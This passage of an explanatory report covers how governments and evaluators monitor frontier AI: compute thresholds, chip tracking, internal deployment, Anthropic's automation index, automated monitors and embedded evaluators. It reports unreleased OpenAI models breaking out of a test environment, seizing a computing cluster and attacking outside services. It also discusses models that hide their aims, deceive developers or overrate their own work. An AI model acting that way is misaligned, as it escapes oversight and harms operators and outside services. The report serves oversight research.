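| 60 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About 7 months |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 20, which becomes a factor of 400 after two years. So nobody can say with confidence whether a threshold set today will be slightly out of date or useless in 2028. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant and applies equally to every ability. The computing power needed to train a model for hacking might fall faster or slower than that needed for biology.

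At any of these rates, the leading companies may stay above the threshold, because they also keep increasing the compute they use. The models that drop below it match what the leaders could do a year or two earlier, which is a problem if those earlier models were dangerous. If a leading model can already break into company networks, for example, a smaller developer may later build one that can do the same without triggering any of the duties. The preamble to California's law acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

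A developer can get a capable model cheaply through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. When New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, it covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). National Law Review's guide to the amended Act lists only the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation test. California's definition counts compute used for a developer's later changes to an existing model, but it does not mention compute spent on a separate teacher model.

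Regulators can lower a threshold. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. Among other things, the agency must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers the law covers.

But lowering the threshold brings more developers under the rule. To keep up with a threefold yearly gain, the Commission would have to divide its figure by 9 within two years, and the number of developers might still be manageable. With a 60-fold yearly gain, it would have to divide by 3,600, which would lower the threshold to about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. That is far below the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP that the Commission's own guidelines use to help identify a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European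 Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The rule would then cover a great many harmless models, and the AI Office would have to find the dangerous ones among them.

The Act's better remedy for this problem is to let the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such models. This works only if somebody has already noticed the model and tested it well, so it depends on the capability tests that compute thresholds were supposed to supplement.

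### Compute that the thresholds miss

UK AISI's hacking tests showed that users can get more out of a finished model by running it for longer. A threshold on training compute doesn't count that extra computation.

Caputo argues that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, weaken the European threshold. He doubts that "cumulative" training compute captures the source of their abilities unless regulators read the term quite broadly. California avoids part of the problem by explicitly counting compute used for reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason. Neither threshold counts the compute customers use to run a model after training.

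Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of inference compute, the user needs a large cluster of chips, which a government that monitors large clusters could still notice. Models that are dangerous on modest hardware are harder to detect. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but the finished model can run on only a few.

Spreading training over many sites could help a dishonest developer avoid detection, because a government inspector looking for a single enormous data center might see several ordinary ones instead. The legal thresholds would still apply, since they count operations wherever these take place, and an honest developer would add up the total and report it.

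Spreading a training run across distant sites has been difficult because the chips constantly exchange results, and connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building. Frontier companies and smaller groups are publishing methods that need less communication. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Monitoring smaller clusters would intrude on more people, and he concedes that a competent adversary might evade the internet providers' checks.

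### Losses that governments could not reverse

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks). He asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to.

The regime he has in mind follows a proposal by Scher and colleagues at the same institute. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

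Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make such a regime fail, and rates how hard it would be to undo each one.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI and greater use of inference compute; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can run and spread without human help |
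| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips that governments cannot track; new chip production that they cannot track; training spread over many sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Efficient methods are hard to take back because people who have read about them can use them again. Most of the other near-impossible cases involve copying. Barnett estimates that the files of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not easily prove the deletion to a rival government, because ordinary training already creates many copies on different machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

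His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes models that are dangerous in themselves, models that could greatly help to build a more dangerous successor, and models that somebody could modify into either kind. A company might therefore pass this point with a model that seems useful and fairly safe, such as one that automates AI research.

Several of these developments make others worse. If governments lose track of chips, efficiency gains matter more because there is more unmonitored hardware to use them on. Efficiency gains also make each untracked chip more useful to someone who wants to train a model in secret.

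The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he gives no probabilities. His top category mixes sudden losses with gradual ones. Once someone has published a dangerous model's files, no government can retrieve every copy. But better algorithms weaken a compute limit gradually, and governments could compensate for a while by lowering the limit. Barnett's remark about large clusters suggests that greater use of inference compute might also remain controllable for some time.

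A ban also needs much more complete information than a warning system. One hidden cluster could defeat a ban if it were large enough to train a forbidden model. A government that mainly wants early notice of the most advanced projects can tolerate many untracked chips, as long as the leading developers report theirs. Barnett accepts that his measures are less useful to governments that will accept less assurance.

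His most important point for anyone monitoring AI is that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict before training what a model will be able to do. He concludes that governments should start tracking chips and requiring developers to report capabilities now, before there is clear evidence of danger. These steps are far less burdensome than a halt, so people can support them without agreeing with his institute about superintelligence.

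### Models that nobody reports

The European notice requirement relies on developers to report their own models. The Commission can itself classify a model that should have been reported, but only after it learns that the model exists.

In late August 2026 the Commission sent companies requests for information about their safety and security measures, and in October it was reviewing more than 30 replies, according to Arab 48. Some requests went to Chinese companies. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not imply that a company has broken the law.

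Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover models that are never released to the public, so companies cannot assume that in-house models are exempt. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a company could decide not to report such a model because it believes in good faith that the Act doesn't apply.

Scher and colleagues would look for concealed projects by combining chip sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Each source can fill gaps in the others. Smuggled chips, for example, may leave no sales records, but they still need power and people to run them.

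People may be the hardest part of a secret project to hide. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so a government that secretly recruited several of the best would risk somebody noticing their absence. Watching for such absences would become much less useful if AI systems took over the research.

Military sites are the hardest to monitor. A state may refuse to let foreigners into a secret data center even if it contains nothing forbidden, so its rivals cannot tell from a refusal whether the state is hiding a forbidden project.

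### Why deterrence depends on observation

Rival governments may also plan to act on what they detect. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let another build superintelligence, because the other might use it to dominate the world or might lose control of it. They expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any such project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either side would destroy both.

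Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that the victim could hardly miss. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, so it must know that the project exists, where it is and how far it has got. The threat also deters the rival only if the rival expects its project to be found.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on AI companies is fairly easy, and that this already makes the threat credible. Arnold disagrees in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that the United States and China are both likely to miss real advances and to misread ordinary activity as a threat.

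A state that watches chips, data centers and compute could miss an advance that comes from a better algorithm or a new way of using data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which was developed with much less infrastructure than American companies were using. He quotes a report that it surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. R1 would not have exceeded a compute threshold either, given that its training compute is estimated at 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

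The opposite mistake could start a conflict. In another of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. If the United States then sabotages the project, China may retaliate for what it sees as an unprovoked attack.

Speed makes both mistakes more likely. If an advance takes only weeks, a government with ambiguous evidence has to choose between waiting for better information, which may come too late, and attacking on a guess. Each side knows the other faces the same choice, which gives both a reason to strike first. Collecting more intelligence may not reduce the tension, because a spy checking a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods. The rival may also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

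### What a visible data center reveals

The best reply to Arnold is that the most advanced projects still need a great deal of equipment that is hard to conceal. Barnett describes a supply chain in which a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the essential machines and memory. Measured by performance, the vast majority of AI chips are in relatively few large data centers. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a site that size is easy to spot in satellite images.

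Satellite images, however, show the building but not what the chips inside are computing. If each chip from the earlier example needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a 946-megawatt site could run about 630,000 of them and perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under five days. One-tenth of the site could do the same in about six and a half weeks while the rest served customers. In satellite images, this would look much like a site that only served customers.

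Under the same assumptions, a developer willing to spend six months could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a site with about 16,000 chips and 24 megawatts, one-fortieth of the power of Colossus 2. If training became three times as efficient each year, the same result would take about 1,800 chips and less than 3 megawatts two years later.

Arnold's concern about missed advances is therefore weakest for a project that needs more compute than anyone has used before, and stronger for a rival repeating what the leaders did two years ago. The leading project matters most for deterrence between superpowers. Smaller projects also matter when the danger is that many groups will acquire a model that can hack or help make weapons, and monitors won't find them by counting large data centers.

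Inspections would reduce the other risk, that a state mistakes a commercial data center for a weapons project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections from each other, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He proposes starting with the easier step of exchanging information about where the major AI data centers are and what each side's models can do.

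An AI inspector would have to learn what a program is doing without learning how it works, whereas nuclear inspectors could count missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems could eventually examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project complies with its declared limits. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive only after a state has passed the critical thresholds.

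## Seeing what happens inside AI companies before release

An AI company's employees know what the chips in its data centers are computing, which satellite images cannot show. They also usually know what a new model can do before any customer does. The company can use a model on its own code as soon as the model is useful, while a public release has to wait for safety work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix problems and test again before deciding whether to release it. The company's engineers may be using the model throughout this cycle.

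*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from April 2025, guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is publicly announced. Outsiders have little data to check this. In a 2026 report on AI research automation, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, finds that US law requires companies to disclose almost nothing publicly about how their internal models compare with the ones they sell.

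Outsiders sometimes learn about a model before its release because of an accident. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Companies also disclose internal use voluntarily, but usually some time afterwards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May, assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 covers events only up to 15 July. METR's review of that report's section on automated research appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the 15 July cutoff.

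According to IFP, outsiders would need to know, among other things, how well internal models handle long and messy tasks, how often people step in when an AI does research, and how a company divides its computing power between training, experiments and serving customers. Companies used to publish more of this. In 2020 OpenAI described the design, training method and data of GPT-3 in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how compute, data and model design affect capability.

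### Why automated research is the hardest gain to see

AI research automation changes how a company works before it changes the company's products. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability on a practice network, but to measure automation they would have to know which work the company's staff still do and how long it takes them.

If a company's next model arrives early, that doesn't show the company is getting more help from AI, because more chips or more staff could also be the cause. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarking shows its recent Mythos models setting a new, steeper trend in capability, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Independent testers mostly measure released models, which may explain part of the difference. A company's choice of benchmarks may also contribute.

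IFP divides the skills needed for AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. The evidence on engineering is stronger. On research taste, IFP cites a project on an open AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% with a similar time budget of five to seven days. This comparison covers only one problem and two people.

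The share of research work that is automated is a misleading measure of research speed because, under Amdahl's law, the remaining human work limits how fast research can go. If automated work takes no time, automating 26% of the work makes research only about 1.35 times as fast as with no automation, while going from 98% to 99% doubles its speed.

In practice, automated work takes time, experiments have to wait for chips, and people have to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's models now produce so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The obvious fix is to let AI do more of the reviewing. That would speed up research but also remove some of the people who might notice something wrong.

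### Anthropic's measurements

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of the company's own AI research its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

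Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, which would make the rise slightly faster. In August, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model that overrates its own contribution would raise the index. The index would also rise if Anthropic switched to a newer model between measurements and that model rated more generously. Other companies could publish similar figures, but nobody could compare them reliably until the companies agreed on what counts as a task and who rates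 it.

The index also doesn't measure how much faster the company is moving. The same percentages could mean a modest gain in speed or more than a doubling. Suppose they are shares of the time all the work would take people without AI. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would run 1.35 times as fast. If, in addition, the 64% on which AI collaborates took half as long, the total time would fall to 42% of the original, and research would run about 2.4 times as fast.

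Anthropic's own judgement in August was towards the lower end. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet put the speedup at two times. On the assumptions above, this would mean that collaboration speeds up the tasks it affects by less than 1.6 times.

For its November review, METR examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This finding and Anthropic's own can both be true because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with the previous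 year, when the company also had different models and resources. Development can therefore speed up a great deal without AI accounting for a doubling.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but that development could accelerate further by default. Anthropic redacted a lot of the review, including exactly what was driving the speed-up, so readers can't check how METR separated the possible causes.

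The September figures also show that people can watch only a small part of this activity. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. In August, it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 to humans, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. An employee who wanted to know what the agents were doing would therefore depend heavily on software to choose which transcripts to read.

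### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53 grew out of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. He called for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and a working group then produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the principle of "trust but verify". FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that the new bill dropped several disputed provisions, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

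SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks that covers models they use internally. They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks when they report activities by the company that they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or break the law.

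New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. IFP confirms that in New York, too, developers' published frameworks must cover internal models. The Act has no whistleblower protection comparable to California's, so employees have to rely on general employment law. Illinois followed California's approach with SB 315.

The EU AI Act requires developers to give notice when a model crosses the compute threshold and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for incident reports, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the Act. Whether any of these duties apply to a model used only inside the company is still unsettled.

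None of these laws requires a company to report that its research has become much more automated. IFP finds that the frameworks under the two American laws need not disclose anything specific to automated research. It also concludes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack, partly because California defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

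This is a serious limitation for monitoring. An incident report comes after harm, or something close to it, has made a gain in capability obvious. The quarterly summaries could help more because they are due even when nothing has gone wrong, but the company writes them and decides which developments to include in its assessment of catastrophic risk. A company could truthfully report that it considers the risk low without mentioning that AI now does twice as much of its research as before.

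Bills in the US Congress would close part of the gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would send confidential summaries of risks from internal use to the Department of Commerce, and require reports of critical incidents within 72 hours that state whether internal use was involved. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would strengthen protection for employees nationally. The AI Incident Reporting Act goes further than either, because an ability alone could trigger a report. A developer would have to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. Companies and officials would still have to agree on what "materially" means, and judging by Anthropic's measurements, they could disagree for months.

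*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report written after SB 53's first year, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the claims. Much of the verification is unfinished. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its network of evaluators and assessors, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

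They also list choices that California still has to make well, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the published frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. A vague framework leaves an assessor with nothing definite to check. Several people who worked on the report have since joined organisations it concerns. One member of the writing group is now at Anthropic, one adviser is at OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services. These moves show how few people have the relevant expertise, but they don't discredit the analysis, which recommends more scrutiny of companies.

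### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and records. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this. Embedded evaluators can look for things that the law doesn't require companies to report and that outsiders wouldn't know to ask about.

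Small trials had already given some reason for optimism. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks probing part of the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each later sent someone to do the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*, even though the companies' own security staff had presumably been looking for such flaws.

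Negotiations over the larger commitment soon turned to publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies also discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

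By 15 October Anthropic had reached an agreement with METR that gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted text.

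Other evaluators start with less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working on these terms as it reviews the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. A trial period is understandable when a company is sharing confidential information with outsiders, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

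OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In the table, "alignment" refers to whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; claims based on staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
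| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A single run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly serve OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks the four assessors are good choices, but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the arrangement, saying it would let the company hide what it wants to.

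What assessors study matters as much as how much access they have. All four assignments concern whether models misbehave or whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. None involves measuring how much of OpenAI's research AI now does, or how far its unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. Anthropic built its automation index partly from Slack messages, so assessors without access to similar records at OpenAI could not easily produce a comparable measure or check one that the company published. They might still come across a gain in capability while looking for something else.

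### Secrets, security and dependence

AI companies object that evaluators could expose trade secrets. Information about a training method may be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a model's risks, so redacting it protects the company but weakens the assessment. McCandlish argues that redaction also serves safety, because telling the world exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would have given rivals "a roadmap" for going faster and increased the risks that worry METR.

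IFP replies that general facts about how AI systems improve are probably well known at all the leading US and Chinese companies, so publishing them would change little. It accepts that some recent breakthroughs should stay secret, and suggests that companies share especially sensitive information only with the US government. This seems a reasonable answer to McCandlish. Anthropic could withhold its method from the public while letting officials, or a second evaluator, check METR's reasoning. The public could then know that someone outside the company had confirmed the result.

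A further objection is that the evaluators depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic and OpenAI choose them, and can decline to invite them again. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. METR takes no payment for such work, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Few other evaluators could expect that much support.

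Commercial ties can create a stronger conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

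Employees may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is correct, evaluators who depend on candid conversations will learn less if staff think they could lose their jobs for talking.

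IFP would make evaluators less dependent on the companies by using public employees. It wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, a direct line to senior officials, and authority to place its own staff inside frontier companies. Government evaluators wouldn't rely on contracts from the companies, but they would need protection from political pressure. IFP also wants CAISI to organise a group of outside evaluators, who could help if one agency missed something or had its budget cut.

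Even a fully independent evaluator would be limited by the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as assessors move from single models to groups of agents. Access to internal records helps with the problem Mallen describes, because an evaluator can study what thousands of agents did in real work instead of inferring it from a test. But it adds to the difficulty Reuel describes, since thousands of agents working together are the kind of system she thinks is hardest to evaluate.

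### How much outsiders should be able to see

IFP recommends that Congress require AI companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, what incidents occur, and what rules they train their models to follow. It asks companies to share technical information about AI progress voluntarily, and advises against requiring this by law. Under this proposal, a company could still withhold its latest results if it thought they were alarming or valuable.

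Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence why it is hard to choose the relevant information in advance. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had to show that every question was clearly connected to the risk that a model pursues unintended aims. It could ask about specific worries, such as whether a model reasoned in a form people could not read, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of.

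The answers then passed through lawyers and communications staff, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything it had received. Even honest answers from a company can leave weaknesses undetected. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner which doors might be unlocked.

She instead prefers total research transparency, the central mechanism of Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China. Roughly speaking, everyone could see anything that an AI researcher at any company could see, including training code and experimental results. Outsiders could also run any experiment that a company's researchers could run. Customer data and the files that make up the models would remain secret.

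Outside scientists could then follow up a strange result without first persuading a company that it mattered. They could discuss it with anyone, including researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise to recognise a dangerous practice and a commercial interest in pointing it out. Checking compliance would also become much easier, because people could see the work for themselves. If automation suddenly made one company's research ten times as productive, its competitors would probably notice within days.

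Cotra accepts that the drawbacks would be enormous. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up most of their intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Publishing methods would also help developers outside the agreement, which is McCandlish's concern on a much larger scale. Plan A depends on governments also restraining the race. Without that restraint, total transparency could make dangerous systems easier to build, and it seems a poor choice for a single country acting alone. Cotra thinks a more limited system based on outside auditing is the likely outcome, and is especially hopeful about embedded assessments.

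*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* defends a position between IFP's and Cotra's. It predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would try to keep it secret, fearing a public backlash, faster competition or a government shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then judge whether the system was safe. If it was hiding its real aims, they might all fail to notice, and they would have strong motives to believe they had taken no great risk. If the system obeyed them, they could use it to gain extraordinary power over everyone else.

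The essay's writer once thought openness would make matters worse by starting a race between developers. He changed his mind because he came to believe the race was happening anyway and China's government would learn of an American project through espionage. He cites the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy from a major rival, but a weaker one for terrorists and small groups, who lack a state's intelligence service. He would therefore also keep the models' files secret.

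It proposes that once a company's models reach an agreed score on certain tests, the company should publish its internal systems' best results on all the capabilities that matter. It also proposes that at least ten thousand outside researchers should be able to use, under close monitoring, every model the company uses itself, and that the company should publish its argument that the system is safe and let employees criticise it without needing permission. These measures would address internal deployment more directly than any law now in force, but the tests that trigger them could still miss a gain in capability.

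One reader of the essay replied that publicity would not change who holds power, because the developers or the president would still decide the system's aims. This is a serious objection to relying on openness to prevent a seizure of power. It is a weaker objection to the safety argument, because ten thousand researchers could find a fault that a few dozen insiders had missed, even if the researchers had no say in what the company did next.

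## What happens after a warning: recognition, false alarms and response

An evaluator who finds something alarming still has to persuade others to act on it. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this may never become easy with advanced AI, because no event before its arrival will make it socially acceptable to be alarmed.

### Smoke without a fire alarm

Yudkowsky drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% did. In five of eight other groups, each with three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

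If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25<sup>3</sup>). In the experiment, someone reported it in only three groups in eight. A common explanation is that each person tries to look calm, glances at the others, and takes their calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps mainly by removing the embarrassment of leaving the building, because everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. He considers it weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and could not recall an alarm in his own life that had meant a real fire.

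Yudkowsky argued that artificial general intelligence would come with no undeniable warning sign, because people can always dispute what a milestone means. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than many had assumed. Experts can also misjudge how far off a technology is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait for an undeniable sign will wait too long.

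Grace (2021) replied that people don't usually escape danger by waiting for an alarm, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm also rang. She also described a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

Grace thinks concern about a risk grows gradually, as evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few accept the embarrassment of speaking early, which makes it easier for others. She agrees that fear of looking foolish slows this process and may make it too slow for AI, but she does not think it stops people from acting altogether. She suggests that a real alarm may help by giving a cautious person something objective to point to. For example, checking the house after smelling smoke may seem nervous, but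 it seems sensible if an alarm has rung.

Events in 2026 support Grace on whether people act. American officials called bank leaders to a meeting about Mythos Preview, and OpenAI paused work on Astra, without waiting for everyone to agree. But the dispute over Mythos Preview showed that Yudkowsky was right that the signs would be ambiguous. Both responses concerned hacking, which banks and officials already understood, so they are weaker evidence of how people would react to signs that an AI system might escape human control.

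### Missed alarms and false alarms

People who act on ambiguous evidence will sometimes be wrong. Suppose one AI model in a hundred is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 safe models. So only 90 of the 1,080 flagged models, about 8%, are dangerous.

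The test is still useful, because a flag raises the probability of danger from 1% to 8%, while a model that passes has only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If a second test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first's, a model flagged by both would have a 45% chance of being dangerous. But two tests often share a weakness, such as practice networks that are easier to attack than real ones, and then the second adds much less.

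The chance that a flagged model is dangerous also depends on how likely danger was before the flag. If one model in ten is dangerous, a single flag means a 50% chance of danger. A monitor should therefore take the same result more seriously in a model already close to a danger threshold.

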